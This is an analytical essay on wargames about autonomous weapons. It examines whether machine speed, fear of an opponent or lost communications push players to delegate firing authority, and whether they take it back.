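| Cargo ship sunk | A harder line after the blockade failed, and a target with no crew | Possibly, if a machine chose the target and nobody had time to check. |
| Anti-submarine aircraft shot down | The same campaign, and again no crew | Possibly. Of all the steps, this is the likeliest to have been a fast automatic shot. |
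| Submarine sunk | The allies' losses up to that point | Probably not. The allies acted after putting up with earlier provocations. |
| Missile attack on the fleets | The loss of the submarine and its crew | Probably not in the decision to retaliate. The defence against the missiles had to be fast. |

Fear of a sudden defeat does not seem to have driven anyone to strike first, since for most of the game each side was responding to what the other had done. It is harder to rule out that leaders lost control within a single step. If China's systems shot down the aircraft before any Chinese officer could consider what the loss would mean to the allies, then speed caused the event that led to the sinking of the submarine, and RAND's conclusion is partly right. Fukuda covers the shooting in one sentence and attributes the escalation to other causes.

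Fukuda names two factors: the principles behind the machines' behaviour were unclear, and players had a low psychological threshold for attacking something uncrewed. Neither depends on the machines' speed. The Americans could have studied the one-ship blockade for a week and still not known its purpose. A message from China explaining it would have helped them more than extra time.

According to Fukuda, RAND sorts autonomous systems by whether they are only software or have bodies that move, and by whether they decide at machine speed or slowly enough for people to work with them. Missile defences are physical systems that move and decide at machine speed. Software that advises commanders is slower, and Fukuda expects its risk to be limited because a person stays in the loop, although that person may not understand the basis for the advice.

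In the game, the order of risk was roughly the reverse. The missile defences caused no trouble during the exercises. The trouble began with the blockade, which came from an AI. That AI sounds much more like an adviser to commanders than a missile defence. If a Chinese officer did approve its plan, keeping a human in the loop made no difference, because the officer passed on an order that made no sense to the other side.

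The quiet exercises do not show that fast weapons are safe. Fukuda mentions no missile or aircraft approaching the ships, so the players may have learned only how China reacted to a setting, not what would happen when the system fired. If a Chinese drone had strayed too close and the defences had destroyed it, Fukuda's account might have supported RAND's conclusion much better.

### Misread machines

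Laird treats misread signals as a separate danger that could arise even with plenty of time to talk. In Laird's example, one side slows its attacks to show restraint, and the other side's autonomous weapons treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. The weapons might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations for an imminent attack.

RAND warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. In the misunderstanding over the blockade, however, people failed to understand a machine, or at least a plan that a machine had produced. One destroyer outside one port could have been a warning, a test or a mistake. The game suggests that people may be just as bad at understanding a machine's intentions, and may not even know whether it has any.

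Breaking Defense, a news site, described a Hoover tabletop exercise that gave both China and the United States large uncrewed forces in a crisis off the Philippines. AI ran some of the craft, and people operated others by remote control. Remote operators can perceive much less of what is going on around their craft, even when the link works. Like AI, they can misjudge a situation that a sailor on the spot would understand.

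More recent writing on AI and escalation treats these causes separately. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists speed as one source of risk alongside miscalculation by machines, accidents, and the bypassing of "human firebreaks", points where a person might have stopped the escalation. In its broader conclusion, RAND similarly blames speed along with the ways machine decisions differ from human understanding, many countries' willingness to use autonomous systems, and their lack of experience with them. The game supports this longer list better than it supports the claim about speed alone.

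The claim about speed also calls for caution because people in a wargame need minutes or hours to decide, so a designer can represent a machine's speed only by telling them that something has already happened. How the designer tells them partly determines whether they feel that events are out of control. Wong's team also went into the game asking about escalation at machine speed, and may have been quick to attribute the worsening crisis to speed.

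All these findings come from one game, in a report that RAND calls exploratory. War on the Rocks notes that a game people play only once or twice is most useful for showing how and why players decide, rather than how often something would happen. The RAND game also concerned a conventional conflict, whereas the worst outcome Laird fears is the use of nuclear weapons.

Putting crews on the cargo ship and the aircraft might have changed this chain of events more than slowing the machines down. If every machine had decided at a human pace, China could still have sent its destroyer, the Americans would still have been baffled, and the submarine campaign could still have followed. If the cargo ship and the aircraft had carried crews, China would have had to decide much earlier whether to kill people. It might have held back, or the missiles might have been fired sooner.

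## Does a faster opponent push players to delegate?

RAND blamed the speed of autonomous systems for the escalation in its game, although the players' moves give that claim little support. Speed could also matter earlier, when a commander decides whether to delegate the authority to fire. A fast enough attack leaves a ship little choice but to defend itself automatically at close range. The argument for letting machines launch attacks is much weaker. The exercises that come closest to testing either argument did not measure delegation.

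### The argument from speed

The argument is that attacks arrive faster than people can approve replies, and the side that replies more slowly loses. Each side would therefore give its machines the authority to fire, even if it didn't want to.

Laird writes that speed attracts military planners because they expect autonomous weapons to make thousands of coordinated decisions at machine speed, and so to act before an opponent has worked out what is happening. If one side gains that ability, the other has a reason to want it too.

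Both premises are vague. Whether people are too slow depends on how many approvals they must give, how long each one takes and how early somebody notices the attack. "Loses" could mean losing a ship or a war, and a country can survive losing a ship without changing how it fights.

The conclusion also assumes that a slower side's best response is to delegate. Laird doubted in 2020 that Russia would try to match American autonomous weapons, because it was short of money and had seldom responded to an American advantage by copying it. Laird expected Russia to prioritize nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The autonomous Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia suggests that this forecast was partly wrong, but a country that cannot win a race in decision speed may still compete in some other way.

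### Eight missiles and one officer

The premise about time is easiest to check for a ship under missile attack. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, where the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until late in its flight. The distance at which it appears, in kilometres, is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's height and the missile's height in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres.

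From there, a missile flying at 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, reaches the ship in about 97 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second takes about 33. The higher speed is realistic. According to RANE's *United States The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008), the Russian missile that NATO calls Sizzler covers its last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. That is roughly 800 metres a second if the miles are land miles, or 900 if they are nautical. It flies that fast only in its final stage, so 33 seconds is a hard case for the ship's defenders.

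Suppose that eight missiles arrive together and that one officer needs eight seconds to approve a shot at each, or 64 seconds in all. Against the slower missiles, the officer finishes with about half a minute to spare. Against the faster ones, the officer has time for only four approvals and finishes the last about one second before impact. Simultaneous arrival is a fair assumption, since Ousborne noted in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* in 1993 that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could time their flights to arrive almost together.

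Eight seconds is quick but not unrealistic. The destroyer USS Carney spent months shooting down missiles and drones that Houthi forces had launched from Yemen. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that the ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that dealing with a ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. That time included detecting the missile, deciding whether the ship could hit it and making sure that nobody was out on deck, so approval alone presumably took less. Even so, the result depends heavily on the eight-second figure.

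| Time for each approval | Approvals before impact at 290 m/s | Approvals before impact at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 12 | 4 |
| 9 seconds | 10 | 3 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 |

A crew can try to gain time before it gives up human approval. It could share the work between two officers, though against the faster missiles they would still finish only a second before impact. An aircraft with its own radar could detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. If it spotted the faster missiles at 100 kilometres, the ship would have 118 seconds, enough for all eight approvals.

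The officer could also approve the whole raid at once. If that took 15 seconds, 18 seconds would remain even against the faster missiles. US policy already accepts an operator selecting a specific group of targets, so group approval would arguably keep a person in the loop. But the officer would look less closely at each object, which matters if one of the eight is a friendly aircraft. Ousborne warned that waters near a coast are crowded with airliners and merchant ships, which makes such mistakes more likely.

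In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, an automated radar-guided gun, destroyed it. Lendon (*A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*) calls the gun the Navy's "last line of defense". At 290 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in less than six seconds, so an approval that took eight seconds would have come too late.

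That attack involved only one missile, and the analyst van Tol said in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that it remained to be seen how well crews and their systems would handle coordinated salvos. Three decades earlier, Ousborne had argued that operators should control the defences through rules set beforehand rather than try to react to each threat in real time. The destroyer captain's two-hour order was a rule of this kind.

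### Why attack is different

By the same arithmetic, players have little reason to delegate attacks. An attacker chooses when to begin, and a fixed target such as an airfield will not move in 33 seconds. Human approval takes eight seconds, a negligible delay in an operation that took days to plan.

Some targets put an attacker under time pressure. A truck can launch a missile and drive away, but the attacker usually has minutes to strike it, which is enough time to get approval if the officer can be reached. Large numbers of targets are a bigger problem, because one officer who spent eight seconds on each of 300 drones would need 40 minutes. Approving them in groups would help here too, although the officer would again know less about each target.

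People who make this argument also tend to confuse the speed of a weapon with the speed of the decision to use it. A missile flying at 850 metres a second gives the ship 33 seconds to respond, whether an admiral took a week to order the launch or a machine chose the moment by itself. The captain therefore has the same reason to automate close-in defence whether or not the opponent keeps people in charge. The opponent's delegation instead affects how suddenly an attack might begin and how quickly the next one might follow. A commander can only guess at that, so fear of a sudden attack may influence the decision to delegate as much as the opponent's actual speed does.

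### How fear could be enough

A small game with invented scores separates the two. Two countries each decide whether to let their machines attack without human approval, and neither can see the other's choice. The table gives one player's score, and the opponent faces the same scores.

| | Opponent holds back | Opponent delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Player delegates | 3 | 1 |

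Both players do best when both hold back. But a player who holds back alone does worst, because the opponent can strike faster than the player can respond.

Let *p* be the player's estimate of the chance that the opponent has delegated. Holding back scores 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* on average, or 4 − 4*p*. Delegating scores 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Delegating is better when 3 − 2*p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one half.

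If a player puts the chance that the opponent will delegate at 40%, holding back scores 2.4 and delegating scores 2.2. At 60%, holding back scores 1.6 and delegating scores 1.8. A rumour or a bad intelligence report could therefore lead a player to switch from holding back to delegating, even if the opponent's weapons haven't changed. If both sides put the chance at 60%, both delegate, and each scores 1 instead of the 4 it would have scored if both had held back. Each side's fear would then have come true, although neither had delegated when the fear began.

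The weapons' actual speed affects the scores. If faster machines could do much more damage to a side that held back alone, that side's score might fall from 0 to −2. The player would then delegate once *p* exceeded one quarter, so a weaker suspicion would be enough.

All this depends on mutual restraint being worth more than delegating alone. Suppose a government believed that being the only side with machine-speed attacks would win it the war, and so scored that outcome 5. It would delegate regardless of what it thought the opponent was doing, and no reassurance would change its mind. Laird gives reason to think that the value of delegating alone depends on the enemy. Acting faster than Iraq or Serbia can decide may be a clear advantage, but doing the same to a nuclear-armed state could frighten its leaders into using nuclear weapons while they still can. A score of 5 might therefore be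 reasonable against Iraq or Serbia but much too high against a nuclear-armed state.

### States that can afford to wait

A state that expects to survive a first attack has less to fear from holding back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) applies this idea to nuclear weapons. The more confident a country is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the less likely it should be to automate in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

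In the game, such confidence raises a player's score for being the only one to hold back. If that score rises from 0 to 0.5, the player delegates only when *p* exceeds two thirds. If it rises to 1, delegating is never the better choice.

Horowitz suggests that this could explain why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has taken an interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be even more tempted. Horowitz also argues that autocratic rulers may want machines because they do not trust their soldiers to obey, which would be a reason to delegate even against a slow opponent.

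Fear may still push leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly to adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack or predelegating authority. Horowitz adds that the perceived pace of war matters more here than the true pace. But AI that recognises an attack sooner could give people more time to think. Software could also save time on the destroyer. If it did most of the checking and cut each approval from eight seconds to three, the officer could approve all eight shots in 24 seconds, but would be partly trusting the software's checks.

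Horowitz offers a theory, and says the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. The theory also applies poorly to a single ship. A captain may be certain that the United States would retaliate for an attack on the destroyer and still want an automatic gun to protect it. Confidence in retaliation is a reason to hold back from attacking, because waiting is less dangerous there than in defense.

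### Players who did not know their rival's AI

Knowledge of a rival's AI did not change strategy in the two CSIS crisis games of 2023. Twenty-nine players advised Green, an invented nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Purple's moves followed a script that made the crisis worse whatever Green did.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how Purple's capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had military AI but not how much Purple relied on it.

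In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four of Green's military advisers and up to 20 Orange personnel. In the third, Purple attacked Green's own airfields, ports and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. In these later rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's forces to target, such as its sensors, decision-making systems or weapons.

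The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of responses, the average severity of their first moves, their choice of targets or their estimates of nuclear risk. The one significant difference came in the third round, when the players who knew little about Purple's AI chose a harsher conventional response, while the others preferred limited strikes.

That difference fits the idea that uncertainty makes people act more forcefully, but it could easily be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. The null results are also weak evidence that there was no effect. With 14 or 15 players in each group, even a difference as large as four players choosing an option in one group and nine in the other would not normally be statistically significant.

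The players' discussions are more useful evidence on this question. Those who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking its decision-making systems to slow the crisis, give people time to respond and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. Some players were also willing to slow their own operations to make room for diplomacy. The argument that a faster opponent pushes players to delegate leaves out the option of slowing that opponent down. This option is also dangerous, since CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear rival could trigger automatic retaliation.

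CSIS did not vary how fast Purple attacked or let players choose a firing setting, so its results are evidence about fear of an unfamiliar opponent and only indirectly about delegation.

In a more recent CSIS exercise, held in July 2026, members of two US House committees defended American transport networks against cyberattacks from an actual AI opponent, which played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the AI agent studied each American move and shifted its attacks to whatever the players had left exposed, from ports to the software that schedules cargo. But the two sides took turns, so the players faced an adaptable opponent more than a fast one. They were also allocating defences, not deciding what a machine could do without approval. CSIS recommends that future exercises vary the warning time, which would bring them closer to testing whether a faster opponent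 pushes players to delegate.

### Cyberattacks faster than the defenders

Speed was the central problem in the US Army's second AI tabletop exercise, held at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The Army's own account, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), describes a half-day event for 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could help.

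This exercise was a discussion, and the opponent was fast only in the scenario. Each executive suggested a way to handle the attack and then took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Nobody lost a network because a person took too long to approve a reply. The Army has not published how many participants would have let software act alone, or under what limits.

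Officials left more interested in delegation. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said his staff needed to work out how much risk to accept from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, wondered whether people should be less closely involved during a wartime flood of attacks than in peacetime. The set-up made such conclusions likely, since the Army had asked for AI tools and the executives came from companies that sell technology. Even so, the people responsible for these networks found the argument from speed persuasive.

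The Army then acted more cautiously. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that the Army planned to start fielding and testing agents with "two potential units". In October, Eubank said that all the command's work with agents still had a human in the loop, even though an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reported that a board was deciding which tasks agents could do unsupervised.

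Eubank may be using "in the loop" loosely. Ceder writes that the AI teams checked in with the human team every day. If an agent can take many actions between check-ins, a person is supervising it rather than approving each action.

Cyber defence is only a partial parallel to lethal force. People can usually undo an agent's mistake when it wrongly blocks an account or disconnects a server, while a missile that hits the wrong aircraft kills people at once. The agent is also acting on the Army's own network. Both differences make it easier to accept mistakes in return for speed, although cutting off the wrong network during a battle could also cost lives. The closest weapon to a cyber defence agent is a gun like Phalanx, which has a narrow defensive job and very little time to do it. An official who would let software block an intruder has not agreed to let a weapon choose whom to attack.

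### The exercise nobody seems to have run

No published exercise appears to have varied an opponent's speed and measured how much authority players then gave to machines. One may exist in a less visible place, and armed forces keep many of their games secret. Teams showed restraint in Hoover's game, but none was under real time pressure, so the result does not show whether a faster opponent would push players to delegate.

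A test with time pressure could also vary how much players fear the opponent. Teams would have either 97 or 33 seconds before a raid arrived. Under each time limit, some teams would read that the enemy had probably let its machines attack without approval, and the rest would read that it probably had not. Every team would then choose separate settings for close-in defence and attack.

If teams delegate only because they are short of time, those with 33 seconds should automate their defences more often but barely change their attack settings. If they delegate out of fear, teams that suspect the enemy of delegating should loosen control over their own attacks even when they have 97 seconds.

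## What do players do when communications may fail?

The officer facing eight fast missiles was short of time but could still approve four shots, approve firing on the whole raid at once, or watch an automatic gun and stop it if it went wrong. If the link to a distant weapon fails, nobody can do any of this. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until contact returns. One with a human on the loop either stops or carries on with the human out of the loop, even though nobody changed its setting.

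More warning does not solve this problem, because a drone that has lost contact cannot receive orders, even if it has ten hours before it must act. Its commander has to decide beforehand what it will do. Authorizing it in advance to attack if contact fails is predelegation.

The enemy can often choose when contact fails, because a jammer can drown out a radio signal with noise. The enemy may therefore be able to trigger whatever order the commander has set for a lost link.

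### Four orders for a silent drone

An uncrewed weapon that loses its link can be ordered to return, wait, finish an attack a person has already approved, or seek new targets. An invented example shows the drawbacks of each order. A navy sends an armed underwater drone to a strait 120 kilometres away. At 6 kilometres an hour the trip takes 20 hours, and the battery lasts 72 hours. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the drone rises once an hour to raise an antenna. At 06:00, just after it arrives, its operator approves an attack on a particular landing ship anchored two hours away. At 07:00 the drone rises again and receives only noise.

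If its order is to return, it will be home in about 20 hours and could not be back in the strait for about 40. It will not hit the wrong ship, but the enemy will have kept it out of the battle for that time by switching on a jammer, and can do the same again.

If ordered to wait, the drone can stay for 32 hours and still have enough power to get home, assuming waiting uses as much power as travelling. That works well if the jamming stops soon. While it waits, patrols may find it, especially when it raises its antenna, and the landing ship may sail. The commander also needs to decide what happens after the 32 hours.

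If its order is to finish the approved attack, the drone reaches the anchorage at 08:00 and strikes. As with some homing missiles, a person chose the target but nobody can cancel the strike. The drone would attack even if a ceasefire began at 07:30. If a hospital ship has taken the landing ship's place, its safety depends on whether the drone can tell the two apart. A time limit on the approval would reduce these risks without removing them.

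If its order is to seek new targets, the drone might, until midnight, attack any ship within a 10-kilometre square that sounds like a warship on its stored list. The enemy can no longer protect its fleet by jamming the drone or moving the landing ship. But jamming now lets the drone choose its own targets, so an enemy captain who jams it to protect one ship may put every other warship in the square at risk.

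Only the order to seek new targets clearly delegates the choice of target. A commander can also combine the orders, for example by telling the drone to finish any attack approved within the past three hours and otherwise return. When it loses contact, the drone may be unable to distinguish between jamming, a broken antenna and the sinking of its operator's ship, although the commander might want a different response to each.

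### Robot vehicles under jamming

RAND put jamming into the rules of a small land battle in 2020, in a project separate from its game about China and Japan. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) describe how they changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop wargame so that an American company could fight a Russian one with robotic vehicles. Participants played the battle twice, with remotely operated robots in the baseline game and fully autonomous ones in the other.

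*Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* (Wallace and Mills, 2021), an article by two US Army specialists in combat vehicles, describes a scenario set in the Baltic states in the 2030s. The Americans attacked a Russian company in a covered and concealed position. They had four tanks, 11 infantry fighting vehicles and 11 armed robots, according to *Russia's First Ever Robot Vehicle Attack Ended Very Badly For the Robots* (Axe, 2024). The Russians had only conventional armoured vehicles.

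In the baseline game, a crewed control vehicle could operate a robot only if it had a direct line of sight and no enemy was jamming the signal. Each control vehicle could handle two robots, so using all 11 at once would have taken six control vehicles. The Russian side had placed backpack jammers before the battle. RAND's analysts, quoted by Axe, wrote that the jammers "substantially limited" the Americans' ability to use the robots, and that the need for a clear signal slowed the advance. Axe adds that the robots often sat idle, moved intermittently, and were lost to enemy fire.

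The Russians could also disable robots without hitting them. Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks*, notes that knocking out a control vehicle also knocked out the robots that depended on it, so the Americans could lose three vehicles to one good shot.

In the other game, the robots could detect, identify and attack targets without human intervention. The rules drew partly on the Army's plans for robotic weapons, but the Army did not envision vehicles with this ability, according to *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study. RAND concluded that the remotely operated robots had easily exploitable disadvantages compared with autonomous robots and crewed vehicles.

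Wallace and Mills call the result close to a foregone conclusion, quoting RAND's statement that the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted". They had a stake in the argument, because they wanted the Army to field remotely operated robots soon instead of waiting for full autonomy, but their criticism is fair. A robot that always does what its commander wants will do better under jamming than one that stops whenever its operator loses the signal, and showing this doesn't require a wargame.

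The designers, not the players, decided how much authority the robots had in each game. In the baseline game, a robot that lost its link could apparently only wait. The experiment therefore shows how much waiting can harm an attacker, but not whether a commander would let robots seek targets to avoid that harm.

The players chose to send the robots ahead as armed scouts, often explicitly as bait. This is a sensible way to use a robot when jamming makes its link unreliable. If it stops in the open and the enemy shoots it, the enemy has revealed a position and nobody has died. The robot is useful to the commander in this role even without authority to fire by itself.

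Players on both sides discussed the machines' strengths and limits throughout, and changed how they used them accordingly. They also identified limitations that engineers should reduce before commanders were likely to accept a system, and capabilities that commanders would need to understand fully. So they did not accept autonomy wholesale, even after seeing how jamming affected the alternative.

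The battle may have made jamming look more useful than it is. According to Tarraf and colleagues, limited reconnaissance and artillery let the Russians stay where they were. Jammers in prepared positions are most useful to a defender who can wait for the attacker. Remote control might have worked much better if the Americans could have located the jammers from their transmissions and shelled them.

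### Underwater drones that kept silent

Underwater, a commander can lose contact with a weapon even if nobody is jamming it. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on a two-day game that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held in November 2025 about a conflict over Taiwan. The participants included former US military, intelligence and defence officials, as well as scholars and industry experts. One team played the United States and another played China, while a control team judged the results and spoke for other countries.

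The American team had long-range, AI-controlled underwater drones that could carry sensors, mine-clearing equipment or explosives. The drones had to stay submerged and communicate very little to avoid detection, so they relied on mission planning and pre-programmed actions. The Americans received much of the information the drones collected only after a mission.

In the first of three turns, China imposed a quarantine, trying to route all ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan through Chinese ports for inspection. The Americans used the drones mainly to watch. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and then exploded, apparently after being hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. China assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. By the third turn, American drones were swarming and sinking Chinese surface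 ships in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan. In the Taiwan Strait, China destroyed the drones faster than replacements could arrive.

The drones sank ships, so somebody on the American side must have sent them to attack. It is not clear what that person authorised, as Garlauskas's report states that the game did not explore how anyone would authorise individual autonomous lethal attacks. The players might have approved particular ships, types of ship, or attacks within an area. The swarms fit an order to seek new targets better than an order to finish an approved attack, because a submerged drone could hardly have received approval for a ship that had just entered the strait. But the control team could judge whether the attack succeeded without asking what the order was.

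At the northern end of the Taiwan Strait, the players relied mainly on drones because they did not want to risk any of their few attack submarines. A submarine out of contact with headquarters still has a captain who can look at a ship and decide not to fire, while an armed drone can only follow its program. The players probably thought of this choice as a way to save submarines, not as a decision about engagement authority. But a commander who sends drones where a crewed submarine might have gone can delegate firing decisions to machines without ever choosing a firing setting.

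The drones would also have had trouble choosing what to attack. Their small sensors made it hard to estimate how far away a ship was, and a mast about one metre high gives a poor view over swells of one to two metres. Their batteries allowed only a limited high-speed run, so a drone that misjudged the distance might never catch its target. The game's participants suggested that China could use cheap vessels to guard the sides of a shipping lane, or double-hulled ships to attract attacks and survive them. Drones ordered to seek new targets might then be wasted on decoys.

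After the game, the American team's leader suggested that the drones could act as a limited, mobile minefield. A drone hunting surface ships along the crowded Chinese coast would often be near civilian vessels, unlike CAPTOR, the US Navy's deep-water mine.

Garlauskas's report warns that US restrictions on autonomous lethal attacks might be hard to satisfy if the drone has no link to a person who can authorise it to fire. Having a contractor operate the drone might not solve the problem. International law on mines also limits where such weapons may go and requires notice to third parties, which conflicts with the weapon's main advantage of being hidden.

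### A nuclear command network that might fail

Players in a much larger series of games did propose transferring authority themselves. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 580 players in 115 teams, who played online or in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% called themselves nuclear experts.

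Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power, Our State. In the first scenario, an equally strong rival, Other State, stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In the second, Other State invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario. They had no live opponent, and nobody told them what their plans had led to.

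Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether a team had a cyberattack that could probably disable its rival's nuclear command network, and whether it learned that the rival had the same weapon to use against the team's own network. A team could face both conditions, one or neither. An attack on a team's network would cut off its ability to launch for an unknown length of time, and the team did not know how to repair the flaw. The threat was deliberately extreme, since a real network with enough backups would be unlikely to fail so completely.

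The teams did not fire their nuclear weapons first when they feared losing control of them, although one theory predicts that a government in that position will.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on the rival's network only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyberattack and a vulnerable network | 38% | 11% |
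| A vulnerable network only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

Teams seem to have become bolder when they could blind the rival, but not when they were vulnerable to the same attack. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed it had led to more nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

But Schneider and colleagues also found that "many teams" with a vulnerable network turned to predelegation or automation. They do not say how many, or compare these teams with those whose networks were safe. Random assignment would have made the network vulnerable for roughly half of the 115 teams, so "many" could mean ten or forty. The finding is good evidence that players thought of this response and were willing to write it down, but weak evidence of how often a vulnerable network leads people to choose it.

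The plans also differ in who would fire. One team predelegated the decision to people, giving lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Another planned to protect its network by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level", which sounds more like handing the decision to a machine. A third wanted to emphasise "dead hand" orders, meaning retaliation that goes ahead even if the leaders cannot order it. A fourth wanted to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

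Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were willing to take the human out of the loop. The wording of these plans only partly supports that, because an officer at a missile site could be the one carrying out a dead-hand order or using the site's own authority, and would then still make the final decision.

The plan that gave authority to lower-level commanders was especially dangerous because an apparent cyberattack on the network could trigger it. If Other State disabled the network to prevent a nuclear launch, it could cause one instead. An ordinary fault mistaken for a cyberattack could also cause a launch. The underwater drone had a similar problem because enemy jamming activated its authority to seek new targets.

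The researchers made the network vulnerable, but teams could respond without predelegating authority. Many proposed repairs or a demonstration that the network could survive, even though the briefing offered no known remedy. Others became more cautious. So the teams that predelegated chose to do so, unlike the players in RAND's land battle. They didn't have to face the consequences, because the scenario ended before a false alarm could test the authority they had given away.

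The reason for predelegating also applies to conventional weapons. A force that can act only on a signal, whether a missile base or a drone, is useless if an enemy can block that signal. But predelegation works less well for an underwater drone, which has no officer aboard to receive the authority a team could pass down to a missile base's commander. Nuclear retaliation can also use targets that people picked long before the crisis, which makes it more like finishing an approved attack than seeking new targets. These plans don't show that players would let a machine choose whom to attack.

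The difference in stakes makes it hard to predict whether players would predelegate more or less often with conventional weapons. Players who accept the risk of an accidental nuclear launch might easily accept the risk of a stray torpedo. But a cabinet that could lose its whole nuclear deterrent has a much stronger reason to take risks than a captain who could lose one drone.

### Finishing an attack after the link is cut

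Companies already sell conventional weapons that are meant to keep attacking after they lose contact with their operators. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, which in some weapons takes over when jamming breaks the operator's control. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones offers a module that it says allows precise targeting after communication is lost, even if the target is moving. Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, has a similar product. These descriptions come from the makers, not from combat results, but they show that armies can buy an alternative to bringing a jammed drone home.

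Such modules seem closest to the order to finish an approved attack. Players in the three games do not appear to have had that order as a separate option, although it is an obvious compromise in which a person can still choose the target but can no longer cancel the attack. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia worked differently because its operators had given it only a category of target.

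To finish an attack, the machine must still be able to recognise its target. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock onto fixed targets without an operator in an emergency, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these images would make less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough training data for a weapon likely to kill people.

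A drone sent to finish an approved attack can also end up seeking a new target in flight. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a truck, the link fails, and the truck drives behind a building. If the drone then locks onto the next truck that appears, it has chosen a new target, and the operator has no way of knowing.

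## Do players take authority back?

Most commanders who give a drone authority to fire can take it back, unless they have lost contact with it. The worry is that players will leave that authority in place after the reason for giving it has passed. No published exercise appears to have tested this, so it is a hypothesis.

To test whether players are reluctant to take authority back, a game has to let the threat fall after they delegate and give them a chance to respond. A player who leaves a ship's defences on automatic while missiles are still likely to arrive doesn't show reluctance. The game would therefore have to record the setting at every move, including moves in which the danger recedes. It would also need to compare teams that delegated earlier with fresh teams deciding at the lower threat level. Suppose 60% of the earlier teams still have the machine in charge after the threat has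 fallen. If 60% of fresh teams would delegate at that same level, the earlier teams are keeping the machine in charge because they think delegation is right, not because they are reluctant to take authority back. Reluctance would show up as a higher percentage among the earlier teams.

### What the games recorded

The games described so far do not settle whether players take authority back, for different reasons. In Hoover's game the president used the weapon whatever the team advised, and Lamparth and colleagues note that first-move choices did not change the second move's briefing or options. UNIDIR's experts rated four separate attacks, none of which was a later stage of another. In Tarraf and colleagues' robot battle, the designers fixed the level of autonomy for each game. RAND's strategic game came closest, because its players chose settings as signals during the conflict, but RAND's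 summary does not mention anyone reversing one.

Other armed forces' games don't show whether players take authority back either. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Can the Robots Save the City?* describes an experiment at the University of New South Wales, set in a city in 2035, in which an Australian force fought an enemy with autonomous weapons. The researchers concluded that future forces will prefer a human in the loop wherever circumstances allow, but will find full autonomy extremely valuable in intense combat. If so, commanders would probably tighten control again when the fighting eases. But the researchers varied the force's capabilities and rules between scenarios, and their summary reports no case of players reversing a setting during a scenario.

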